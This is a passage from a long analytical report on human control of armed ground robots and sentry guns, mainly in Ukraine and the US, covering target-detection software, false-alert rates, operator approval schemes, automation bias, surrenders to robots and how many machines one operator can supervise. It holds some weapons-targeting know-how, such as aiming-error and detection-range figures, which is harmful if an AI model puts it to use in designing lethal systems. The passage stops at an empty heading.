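Once its crew has set a sector, a Ukrainian gun turret can scan it and alert the operator when something moves. Makar, NC13's commander, described the alert to Ukrainska Pravda as "Look, someone is coming."

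The simplest way to detect movement is to compare each picture with the one before and look for parts that have changed. This also picks up branches moving in the wind. When the turret turns, the whole picture shifts, so the software has to line up the pictures before comparing them. Heat helps distinguish a person from the ground at night, when the person is usually much warmer, but is a poor guide on a summer afternoon, when the ground may be just as warm. More advanced software is trained on thousands of labelled pictures to recognise people and vehicles. It draws a box round each likely object, assigns a label and a confidence score, and raises an alert if the score is high enough.

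To follow an object, the software estimates its speed, predicts where it should be in the next video frame and looks for a match nearby. This usually works while someone is crossing open ground, but when two people cross paths, the software can mix them up, and an operator's approval to shoot one of them may then apply to the other.

Software also corrects the aim. Ukrainska Pravda reports that developers tailor the calculation to each weapon, allowing for distance, ammunition, wind and the target's speed across the view. For a grenade launcher that fires over cover, the calculation also requires the launcher's position and heading. A one-degree error in heading moves the point of impact by about 17 metres at a range of one kilometre. Better aim makes a shot less likely to hit a bystander, but more likely to hit someone the software has wrongly identified as a target.

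### People, soldiers and enemies

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of widely available detection software on military pictures that could not have been in its training data. The 3,316 pictures came from 80 videos of people, cars, tanks and other armoured vehicles, filmed in France and in snowy Norway. The researchers measured average precision, a score that rises when the software finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws boxes around them more accurately. Every off-the-shelf version scored at least 58 per cent on people who appeared large in the picture, but no version reached 10 per cent on small objects filmed from the air.

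Distance and the lens determine how large a person appears. In an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers an angle of 10 degrees, a person 100 metres away is about 200 pixels tall, which counts as large in this test. At a kilometre, the same person is about 20 pixels tall and counts as small. A lens with a narrower field of view would enlarge the person but cover less ground, so the turret would need longer to search its sector.

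The scores probably understate how well the software would work in use. A box that left out a tank's gun barrel, for example, lowered the score even though the software had found the tank. The software was also trained on civilian pictures, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that it still needs military ones. Developers in Ukraine have plenty of these. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones can now recognise targets from an average of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres. Their software needs a constant supply of new pictures because the enemy keeps finding new ways to avoid detection.

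A camera can record the differences between a person and a bush, because the person is warmer, has arms and legs, and walks about. A soldier and a civilian may differ only in their clothes or in what they are carrying. With the camera described above, a rifle a kilometre away is about ten pixels long and less than one pixel thick, which makes it hard to tell from a hoe. An enemy lookout dressed as a farmer and standing in a field can look the same as a farmer at any distance, because the only difference is that he is reporting what he sees. Liezenga and colleagues used only two labels, "person" and "vehicle", and note that a human operator would have to judge the threat.

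*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons exaggerate the difficulty of identifying lawful targets. In a war between uniformed armies, it says, software mainly has to match clothing to an enemy uniform about as well as a soldier could, and machines can already do this. It adds that commanders can keep a weapon away from places where it would make mistakes. The argument is reasonable for a trench line that civilians left years ago, but much weaker for a checkpoint, where an attacker may be wearing ordinary clothes. Recognising a uniform is also not enough to identify a lawful target, because medics and chaplains wear uniforms and the law protects them from attack.

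### Two false alerts in three

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alerts when few of the objects it scans are hostile. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 moving objects pass in front of a turret and 10 are hostile. The detector catches 95 per cent of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 990. On average, that produces 9.5 true alerts and 19.8 false ones, so about two in three alerts are false.

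This happens because harmless objects are so much more common than hostile ones. The same detector gives very different results when the proportions change.

| Hostile objects per 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 95% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 16% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% |

A turret's alerts will be almost all true in a manufacturer's staged attack, where half the moving objects are hostile, and almost all false when an army uses it on a quiet border, where few are. Both measurements are correct, but the test is a poor guide to how the turret will perform on the border.

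In the example with 10 hostile objects, a gun that fired at every alert would shoot at about 20 harmless ones. If an operator checked each alert and got one in 20 wrong, the gun would shoot at about one harmless object and still engage nine of the 10 hostile ones.

That result depends on the operator and the software making different mistakes. Both may mistake a length of pipe on a man's shoulder for a weapon. The operator's error rate may also change during a shift. After a run of false alarms from foxes and blowing plastic bags, the operator may start to dismiss alerts without checking them properly, and could then miss a real attacker. If the software is nearly always right, the operator may instead approve its proposals without proper checks.

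### What the operator has decided

An operator's decision can cover very different things, depending on how the army has arranged the approval.

| Arrangement | What the person decides | What is left to the software | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves each shot | That this target may be shot now | Which targets to propose and where to aim | The patrolling Ukrainian turret |
| The person approves a target or area | That the weapon may attack this object, or whatever fits its settings inside a boundary | When to fire and, within an area, perhaps at whom | Some Russian drones; the Wolly 40's area mode |
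| The machine fires unless stopped | Whether to switch the weapon on and whether to interrupt it | Choosing targets and firing at them | The Super aEgis II in its on-the-loop mode |

The operator's decision is most specific when they approve each shot, because it concerns somebody who is on the screen at that moment. The software still influences that decision through what it shows. If it draws a box around one of three people in a field, the operator will probably study that person and pay less attention to the child behind them.

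When an operator approves a target in advance, time passes between the decision and the attack. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes an analyst who says that Russian drones can increasingly pursue a target after an operator has set it. Little is likely to change before a drone reaches a tank a few seconds away, but a person may surrender in that time, and the operator may no longer have a link to call the drone off.

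An operator who marks an area leaves much more undecided about who will be hit. The Wolly 40 grenade-launcher module can store 10 to 15 targets and can also fire across a marked wood. Makar described this fire as a zigzag across the zone, which suggests that the turret spreads its grenades over the wood rather than aiming at individuals. The operator would then be making much the same decision as an artillery officer who orders guns to shell a wood. Both should have reason to believe that enemy soldiers are there, though neither picks out particular people.

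The most important question is who establishes that the infantry are present, and when. Makar's description does not make clear whether the operator or the turret does this. If the turret waits for movement and then starts firing by itself, the operator has approved an attack on whoever enters the wood later. Somebody walking at 5 km/h covers more than 800 metres in ten minutes, so they could have been well outside the wood when the operator last looked. Here too, a designer can make the approval expire, perhaps after a minute, or limit the number of grenades it covers.

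If the gun fires unless stopped, the operator has to catch each mistake in time. With the 29 alerts in the earlier example, the operator would have to stop it about 20 times. Missing one in 10 of these would lead to about two attacks on harmless objects. If the operator had to approve each shot instead, missing the same alerts would cause no such attacks, though the gun might fail to stop an attacker if the operator missed a real threat.

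Some aerial drones may already give people no chance to interrupt an attack. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on electronic warfare, who says Russia uses drones that identify and strike targets without an operator and do not distinguish military targets from civilian ones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says nobody has fielded full autonomy, although Russia's V2U drone comes closest. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because CSIS uses "full autonomy" to mean that a machine receives only a goal and also plans its own route, which an autonomous weapon need not do.

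### Who fires in Ukraine

Ukrainian officers consistently say that a person decides when a ground robot fires. In MyJoyOnline's report, an officer in the 33rd Mechanised Brigade who uses the name Afghan explains that a robot can misidentify someone or attack a civilian. NC13's deputy commander told Washington Monthly that "only a man can pull the trigger." The analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that children and elderly people still live where Ukrainian forces operate, and that Ukrainians oppose letting robots decide to kill. Ukrainska Pravda gives a more practical reason, to avoid shooting Ukrainian soldiers.

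That motive makes the statements easier to believe, since a unit has good reason to distrust a gun that might fire at its own men. But outsiders can check very little, because combat videos show a gun firing but not whether somebody pressed a button. On the mission that Tamar Jacoby watched, NC13's operators steered by hand for five hours but lost their carriers before anyone had to decide whether to detonate them.

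A unit could offer better evidence by publishing records of what the software proposed, what the operator ordered and when. Publishing them during a war would help the enemy learn how to deceive the software, but an army could still show them in confidence to an outside inspector. None of these reports mentions such an inspection.

Even public claims about whole operations can be hard to match to events. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that ground robots and drones alone had taken a position and the Russians there had surrendered, but he did not say where or when. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggested he meant Khartiia's all-robot attack near Kharkiv, but a spokesperson for the unit had told The Wall Street Journal only that soldiers found Russian bodies there. A surrender to the 3rd Assault Brigade in summer 2025 seems to fit Zelensky's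 description better.

The present practice may also change. DevDroid, which makes some of the best-known gun robots, told MyJoyOnline that it plans to build machines that travel to a place by themselves, watch for enemy soldiers, engage them "if necessary" and return. If such a robot did this without contacting anyone, it would be an autonomous weapon. The company might still have it contact an operator before firing, but the description does not include this step.

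### A gun bought against drones

In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog, a robotic gun mount made by Allen Control Systems, for its vehicle-mounted defence against drones. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) puts the initial prototype contract at $6.2 million. The mount carries a 7.62 mm machine gun with an effective range of 800 metres. Its software detects, identifies and tracks a target, then prompts an operator for approval to fire. The company says destroying a drone can cost as little as $10, far less than using missiles that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

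The company's footage shows the Bullfrog switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground. TechSpot saw no sign of software that would stop it from picking out people, though the Marines' version may have settings or restrictions that the sales video does not show. Tracking a person is not much different from tracking a drone, so an army could change what the gun is used for by changing its software or the orders for its use, without buying a new weapon.

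This change would make it much harder for the operator to decide whether to approve firing. Little besides birds and friendly drones can be mistaken for an attack drone, and shooting down a friendly drone by mistake usually costs only money. But many innocent people could be mistaken for attackers, and a gun with a rate of fire of up to 850 rounds a minute can fire about 14 bullets at the wrong person in one second.

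Crews also have less time to decide whether to fire at a drone than at a person. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses the gun's 800-metre range in 29 seconds, so crews have to learn to approve shots quickly. Someone on foot takes nearly ten minutes, which leaves time to look carefully. A crew that has spent months approving shots at drones within seconds may not slow down when the target on the screen is a person.

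An operator with a clear picture and enough time can refuse to fire on a target that software has selected, tracked and recommended, so TechSpot goes too far in arguing that the final button press means little. Its argument is closer to the truth when the operator sees only a small box and a countdown. An army that wants the gun only for drones could have the software block fire below a certain angle or at anything it labels a person. Changing that block should require a commander's decision and new training for the crew, because their job would change.

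### Surrendering to a machine

A person trying to surrender needs somebody to notice, stop the attack and take custody of them. In two well-documented Ukrainian cases, people used machines for parts of this but made the decisions themselves.

The 3rd Assault Brigade announced the earlier surrender on 9 July 2025 (Hubina, 2025, *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*). According to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, an FPV drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines had struck the entrance to a Russian dugout near Kharkiv. A second robot was approaching to hit it again when two survivors held up the cardboard sign. The operators called off the strike and flew a small quadcopter down to the men, who followed it and lay on the ground. A Ukrainian soldier approached only after that, Jacoby writes. Ukrainian infantry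 occupied the treeline within 15 minutes.

The published picture of the sign comes from an aerial drone above the dugout, and Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* also says that the Ukrainians identified the message through a drone. The robot carrying the mines may not have had a view of the sign. Somebody had to use the drone's picture to decide what order to give the robot. Software that relied only on the robot's own camera might have continued the attack.

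The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives a different account of what appears to be the same event. It reports that a ground robot launched a rocket and broadcast the message "Surrender or die", and that 17 Russians came out. The brigade's account is probably more reliable, because its operators described the event themselves and released video with it. In both accounts, an aerial drone guided the prisoners and soldiers took them into custody.

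In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to the Droid TW-7.62, a robot armed with a machine gun. Footage shows them approaching it one at a time in white winter camouflage, taking off their equipment and lying down beside it (SOFX, *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault*, 2026). One was covered in blood (Hambling, *The Advance of Robots on the Ukrainian Front*, 2026). *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) called the robot "autonomous", but its manufacturer, DevDroid, said that the mission "was completed remotely" (Litnarovych, *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*). An operator was therefore probably watching the men through the robot's camera.

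Litnarovych's sources and the Lowy Institute place the event near Lyman, while Olumba (2026) places it in Zaporizhzhia, a different part of the front. The reports do not describe who collected the prisoners. UNITED24 Media lists the case among several in which operators kept surrendering soldiers in view until ground forces could take custody of them, so ground forces presumably collected these three too.

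Following a drone into captivity can be dangerous. ArmyInform's *Our drone took prisoners — a Russian one killed them* (2026) describes four Russians who left their dugout and followed instructions from a loudspeaker on a Ukrainian drone. A Russian FPV drone attacked them on the way, and only two survived. This account comes from the Ukrainian unit involved. A soldier escorting them could have led them under cover or treated the wounded, but would also have been in danger from the Russian drone.

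*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that software could also recognise surrenders. The law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, so the software would have to recognise signals such as raised hands, a white flag or weapons on the ground, not guess the soldiers' private intentions. Some systems already recognise such gestures, according to the article.

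That would probably have been enough for the men who walked up to the Droid one at a time, but it might not have been at the dugout, where the signal was a handwritten sentence on cardboard. A programmer could add written signs to the list, but frightened people will keep using signals that nobody thought to include. A human operator can understand most of these without having seen them before. The bleeding man in January might have been too badly hurt to raise his arms, and software that waited for that gesture would have treated him as a fighter.

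### Too much trust and too little

People sometimes accept automated advice when they should not, which researchers call automation bias. They also sometimes reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked for both errors in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries.

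Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either software or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made some recommendations wrong. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the software's advice in 9 per cent of trials.

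The cadets changed their answers roughly 40 per cent less often than the public. They also paid more attention to what they knew about the adviser, switching in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described it as thoroughly tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The public switched about equally often under either description. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may help.

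Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. In the practice rounds they got 77 per cent right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets also took the test later, in 2025 rather than 2022, when people had more experience of AI. The study still suggests that gun operators should practise identifying targets without the software, so that they can compare its proposals with their own judgement.

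The participants in the experiment were not tired or in danger, and none had months of experience with the software. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people made more automation errors when advice was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a turret's software may therefore make its remaining mistakes harder for the operator to catch. An army could mix known false targets into the alerts during training to keep operators checking, though doing this on a live gun would be reckless.

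Air-defence crews have used target-classification software for decades. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, followed that classification and fired.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examined 28 air-defence systems and a series of such accidents. It found that as software took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, with few tasks but very hard judgements to make. Bode and Watts argue that operators need to understand how the software chooses targets and where it fails, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the software's choices. An operator who has ten seconds to respond to a labelled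 box on one camera meets none of these conditions very well.

Bode and Watts, who support a treaty on autonomous weapons, selected cases in which something had gone wrong, so their study cannot show how often operators prevented accidents. But it does show that a trained person at the controls is not enough by itself to prevent accidents.

One of their cases also shows the opposite error, trusting the machine too little. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

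### Mistakes made in fear and haste

The Vincennes shows why some people want machines to take over more of the decision. Software does not panic, get tired or want revenge. Soldiers who meet an enemy at close range may shoot because they fear that a raised hand is hiding a grenade. Hambling points out that taking prisoners remotely spares the captors split-second, life-or-death decisions.

Much of this benefit comes from distance, so an army can have it without letting software fire. When the three Russians approached the Droid in January, they could have destroyed the robot, which costs $26,000 to $29,000 by Hambling's figures, but they couldn't have hurt its operator. The operator could therefore wait to see what they did. A remote operator may still be afraid for soldiers near the target, and the video delay can cause mistakes. But an operator in a bunker has less reason to shoot first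 than a soldier facing the same three men.

Software can also block the trigger when it recognises raised hands or a child in the picture, and show the operator why. A shot would then need both the operator's approval and no warning from the software, so either could prevent the other's mistake. On the Vincennes, such a block would have forced the crew to consider that their own system had identified an airliner.

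An enemy could exploit such a block by pretending to surrender and then attacking, so the operator would need a way to override it. The override should require a deliberate second action and, when there is time, ideally a second person. This would delay firing by a few seconds in a real attack. The delay matters much less to an operator in a bunker than to a soldier in a trench, but it could matter a great deal to any soldiers the gun is protecting.

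## How many machines one person can supervise

On the night Tamar Jacoby spent with NC13, five people in the command centre worked for five hours to move three explosive carriers towards a Russian bunker. Three operators steered one vehicle each, a commander called out turns, and a navigator sat with them. The lead operator needed both hands to steer, according to Washington Monthly. After sunrise, an aerial drone, presumably flown by someone else, also filmed the route.

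Stationary guns need fewer people. Ukrainska Pravda reports that when large armed UGVs are dug in behind the front, one operator can control three or four sectors at once, presumably with a gun in each.

The main reason for the difference is how long the operator can look away from each machine. A carrier moving at 6 km/h travels about 17 metres in ten seconds, far enough to reach a mine or drop into a crater. A dug-in gun stays in place while its software scans for movement, so the operator can leave it alone until it raises an alert.

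### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise without the machines' performance falling. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore it.

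Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a machine can run unattended for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While it runs, the operator can attend to three other machines for 20 seconds each, so one person can supervise four machines (the fan-out). A vehicle that needs constant steering has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is one.

The "plus one" assumes that a machine keeps working while the operator attends to it. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, instead divide the time a robot stays active after a command by the interaction time. If the machine in the example stands idle while it gets help, their formula gives three. The operator still looks after four machines, but on average only three are working.

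Crandall and colleagues present their figure as an upper limit for identical machines that do separate jobs. For a mixed group, they check whether each machine can wait while the operator deals with the others. Two guns that need 20 seconds each would keep an operator busy for 40 seconds, so the operator could not also supervise a vehicle that can wait only 30 seconds.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as acceptable performance, and a stricter standard shortens the neglect time. A supply cart may be performing acceptably if it is still moving towards its destination, but an armed vehicle near a village may need somebody who can stop it within a second or two, even when it is driving perfectly.

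Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate the share of a person's time that each robot demands. In the example, each machine needs 20 seconds out of every 80, or 25 per cent, so four would leave the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. Three machines would take up 75 per cent, so two would be safer. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggest that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

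Cummings and Mitchell add the time a machine spends waiting for the operator:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, the example becomes 60 divided by 40, plus one, or 2.5. In practice, that is two machines, or three if the army accepts that one of them will sometimes perform badly. The revised formula treats a machine's waiting as if it used up the operator's time. This makes sense when the operator is idle and has not noticed the problem, but less sense when the operator is busy helping another machine. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person can control.

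### When every gun needs help at once

Both formulas use averages, which can be very misleading for a weapon that is quiet for weeks and then comes under attack. If each sentry gun raises one alert every ten minutes and the operator takes 30 seconds to check it, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 21. The three or four sectors reported by Ukrainska Pravda are probably closer to what one person could manage in a fight.

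If four guns detect people at the same moment and the operator needs 20 seconds to judge each picture, the operator will not look at the last one for a minute. In that time a runner at 15 km/h covers 250 metres, and a motorcyclist at 60 km/h covers a kilometre. If the attack continues, the operator can't safely leave any of the guns after dealing with its first alert, so the neglect time falls to zero and the fan-out to one.

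Machines on a quiet border may need help at unrelated times, but an attacker can approach several guns at the same time, as Hamas did along the Gaza fence. Machines that work as a group also tend to need attention together. When NC13's leading carrier backed up towards the other two, one person supervising all three might have had to move them all at once.

### Races in a maze and four simulated aircraft

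Olsen and Wood measured fan-out by having people race simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. Each person had 18 robots, far more than anyone could use, and the researchers counted how many were moving on average. They tried three kinds of software and two densities of obstacles. In each competition, eight people ran eight races.

| What the robot does at an obstacle | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
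|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way round | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Better software made the largest difference, but the surroundings mattered too. A fan-out that a manufacturer measures on an open training ground could therefore be much too high for a wood full of craters.

Tripling the speed of the simplest robots reduced fan-out further, from 2.5 to 0.9, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. Ukrainian crews could therefore supervise more vehicles by driving them more slowly, though this would increase their exposure to drones. A smaller screen that forced people to scroll cut the fan-out of the best robots from 5.1 to 4.0, so a cramped operator station can cancel some of the benefit of good software.

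These robots never crashed and were not under fire, but people still often stepped in before a robot needed help, because they saw it heading for a dead end or did not trust it to find a way round. They therefore left the robots alone for less time than the robots could have run unaided.

Cummings and Mitchell tested a task closer to combat. Twelve people, nine of whom had flown aircraft, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes to the plan and the other with 13. The researchers compared four versions of the display, each used by three people.

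Aircraft waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed that they needed anything, and only 35 seconds in queues while the operator dealt with another aircraft. Operators forgot to fire at targets, left aircraft circling or let them fly into dangerous areas. When Cummings and Mitchell put the delays from the busier session into their formula, the predicted fan-out fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display.

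One display marked periods when several aircraft would need attention and suggested how to rearrange the schedule, but the operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used it, so the result could partly reflect who they were, though it fits a familiar problem with helpful software, that managing the advice can become an additional task.

The smallest reduction, 36 per cent, came from a display on which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This arrangement puts the person on the loop. The formula gives it a higher fan-out because it saves attention, but the formula measures only how long aircraft waited, and an operator who never looked at the target would cause no delay. An army that chooses a control system for its high fan-out may therefore get one in which people check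 less.

### Long watches and interruptions

Too little work can be as much of a problem as too much. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose awareness when they are overloaded, bored or have come to rely on the machine. NC13's operators were still concentrating after five hours, according to Jacoby, probably in part because steering gave them something to do every second. Someone watching four empty fields has no constant task like that, and neither the maze races nor the half-hour sessions tested how well a person would keep watch at four in the morning.

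An operator who returns to a machine also needs time to understand what has happened. With a sentry gun, this means remembering which way it is facing, whether friendly soldiers are in front of it and whether a man by the wall was there before. Crandall and colleagues point out that the machine's performance may keep falling while the operator catches up. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure how long this took, because mouse movements showed which aircraft a person had selected but not when they understood that aircraft's situation.

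If catching up takes ten seconds in the earlier example, it uses half of the 20 seconds of attention. A display that replays the last few seconds before an alert might shorten this catch-up time. The US Army's research laboratory has also tried using sounds and vibrations to keep crews aware of what their robot is doing (U.S. Army, *Researchers improve human-AI interaction for combat vehicles*).

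### The US Army's trials with soldiers

The US Army studied these questions with real vehicles for its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme, which later stalled. It hoped that one soldier would eventually oversee a group of robots, according to Breaking Defense's *Two Men & A Bot* (2020), but in the trials each robot had a driver and a gunner who also operated the sensors. The driver and gunner sat in the back of a converted Bradley that followed the robots.

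| Trial | Robots | Control vehicles | Soldiers in them | Soldiers per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Carson, 2020 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| 2024 plan | 4 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2024, after the July exercise | 4 | 3 | About 15 | About 3.75 |

*Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* (Lacdan, 2020) gives the 2020 figures. *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (Breaking Defense, 2024) describes the plan for 2024, in which each control vehicle would hold a driver and two pairs of robot operators. During an exercise that July, the soldiers found that two control vehicles were not enough for four robots and asked for a third. The army did not disclose how many people sat in each vehicle, so the total of 15 people assumes the planned crew of five in each of the three.

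An ordinary Bradley has a crew of three, so the robots needed about as many soldiers as a crewed armoured vehicle, or slightly more. The U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* says the platoon also needed the extra vehicle to communicate on several radio networks. Its use therefore does not prove that the operators were overwhelmed.

The soldiers at Fort Carson had trouble judging terrain that a driver on board would hardly think about. Sergeant Matthew Morris could not see down steep slopes well enough to be sure the robot would not overturn. The sensors could not distinguish a shallow puddle from one eight feet deep. Another sergeant, Scott Conklin, said that a crew of two could handle the extra work but that the frantic pace of the all-round cameras made the robots hard to operate.

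Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, report firing results for four of these crews. Three crews passed 20 of 21 exercises between them. The fourth, which was the least experienced, passed only three of seven because it was slow to identify and hit targets. A single crew is limited evidence, but the result suggests that having two people per robot does not make up for inexperience.

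The drivers trusted the equipment even less than the gunners did, rating the cameras and related systems at 26 out of 100 on average, compared with the gunners' 51. Soldiers did many tasks by hand that the software was supposed to do. They had some good reasons, since the equipment was new and had technical faults, and the robots could travel only slowly when driving themselves. Software doesn't free up soldiers' attention if they switch it off, so an army can't estimate its staffing from what the software can do.

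The second large trial, at Fort Hood in 2022, used 12 robots and six control vehicles, still only two robots per vehicle. The army had concluded from the first trial that a two-person crew could drive, shoot and communicate, but that long operations would require technology to reduce the mental burden, according to *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* (Aliotta, 2022).

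Navies disclose less about how many operators each vessel needs. A person steers each Magura, so the six that attacked the Ivanovets presumably needed at least six operators for the final run. A larger vessel that navigates by itself should need much less attention in open water, where it may have several minutes to alert an operator, so one person might supervise several. If two enter busy straits at the same time, each could need its own operator, and a navy that staffed only for open water would have too few operators when a collision was most likely.

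### Arranging the work

The army had reason to separate the driver from the gunner, because crews smaller than three have tended to be overwhelmed in combat since 1940. One person in such a crew had to watch the path, the current target and the next threat. Another Breaking Defense article describes a plan that added a sergeant to coordinate each pair of robots, restoring a role like the traditional commander's.

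Having a separate driver and gunner matters most when a vehicle has to move and fight at the same time. If the gun stays locked while the vehicle travels, one person can drive it into position, stop, and then operate the gun. This would suit most of the defensive work of Ukrainian gun robots. It would work badly in an assault, where the operator could be looking for a target when the vehicle reached a ditch.

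Designers can also limit how many weapons one operator can arm at once. An operator could watch four cameras but arm only one gun, so that no gun is ready to fire while its operator is looking at another screen. In a large attack, the other three guns would not fire until more operators arrived. Colleagues resting next door could probably reach their seats in time if the guns overlook open desert, but not if attackers can hide in an orchard 300 metres away.

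Sharing operators between groups of guns reduces this problem. NASA's *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* examines a similar arrangement for civil aircraft, in which a team of remote pilots jointly manages a larger number of flights and switches between them. Suppose four operators normally watch four guns each. If attackers approach one group, each operator can take one of its guns, but alerts from the other 12 will go unanswered for a while. An operator who takes over a gun also has to understand an unfamiliar scene, and in an attack along the whole line each operator would still have four guns to handle.

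Software can rank alerts that arrive together. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warn in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that failing to attend to urgent tasks in time can be catastrophic, and they discuss using computers to direct the operator's attention. A person close to an armed gun should rank above a cart with a low battery. Other choices are harder, because an enemy could send a few people towards one gun so that a quieter approach elsewhere ranks lower. The display should therefore also show how long each alert has been waiting, and false alerts should be rare enough that the operator still takes the highest-ranked alerts seriously.

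There is much less evidence on how long a shift should last. Regular breaks from the screen seem sensible, especially for operators watching quiet sectors, though each change of operator requires a proper handover. An army could test how long operators stay alert by staging intrusions at different hours of a real shift, with the guns unloaded, and counting how many the operators miss.

Operators need training in more than the controls. Before the US Army's 2024 trial, they practised direct driving and automated convoys, studied the terrain on foot, worked with long-range networks and completed gunnery tests, according to Shephard Media. A Ukrainian army spokesperson told Washington Technology that not every aerial drone pilot can sit down and carry out a ground mission, because there are far more obstacles. Neither account mentions practice in handling several emergencies at once, which an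 operator responsible for four guns would need.

Commanders need training too. A Khartiia officer known as Matematyk told Ukrainska Pravda that headquarters sometimes send combat robots on missions without considering what the machines can do. He wants specialists to adjust the tasks, which is probably right but adds another skilled person to the staff.

### Do the machines save people?

RAND judges that remotely operated ground robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. NC13's deputy commander told Jacoby that the robots need men to maintain, arm and pilot them. The unit has its own maintenance hub, and its machine gun at the crossroads needed a service crew and drone pilots as well as an operator.

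Counting one operator per machine also ignores shifts. A seat that must be staffed around the clock takes three people on eight-hour shifts, or six if they spend half of each shift away from the screen. If that seat controls four sentry guns, the army needs six operators. Four guard posts with two soldiers in each would take 24 people on the same shifts. The guns could therefore save up to 18 people, minus the technicians, reserve operators and soldiers who respond when someone crosses the line. Some saving would probably remain on a long, quiet border. The thinly manned Gaza fence showed the danger of counting the response force as part of the saving.

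Supply carts can reduce the number of soldiers needed even if each cart takes several people to operate. A cart carrying 500 kilograms moves as much as 25 soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each, so even with a crew of five it would need far fewer people, provided it usually arrives. This saving comes from the cart's strength and does not depend on one person supervising a whole fleet. Armoured combat robots currently neither replace the labour of many soldiers nor let one person supervise several machines. They can keep people farther from the enemy, but each needs three or four soldiers, so they free nobody for other work.

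The operators may also differ from the soldiers they replace. The 3rd Assault Brigade encourages wounded veterans to return as drone operators, and one of the three people steering NC13's carriers that night was a double amputee. This helps an army short of infantry even if its total number of soldiers stays the same.

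## Laws and official rules on human responsibility

A soldier who fires a sentry gun from a control room has the same legal duties as one who fires a rifle from the fence. The law of armed conflict regulates what people attack and how, and very little of it depends on where they are. Many of its main rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty but accept many of its rules as customary law, which binds every state.

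### The rules in a fight

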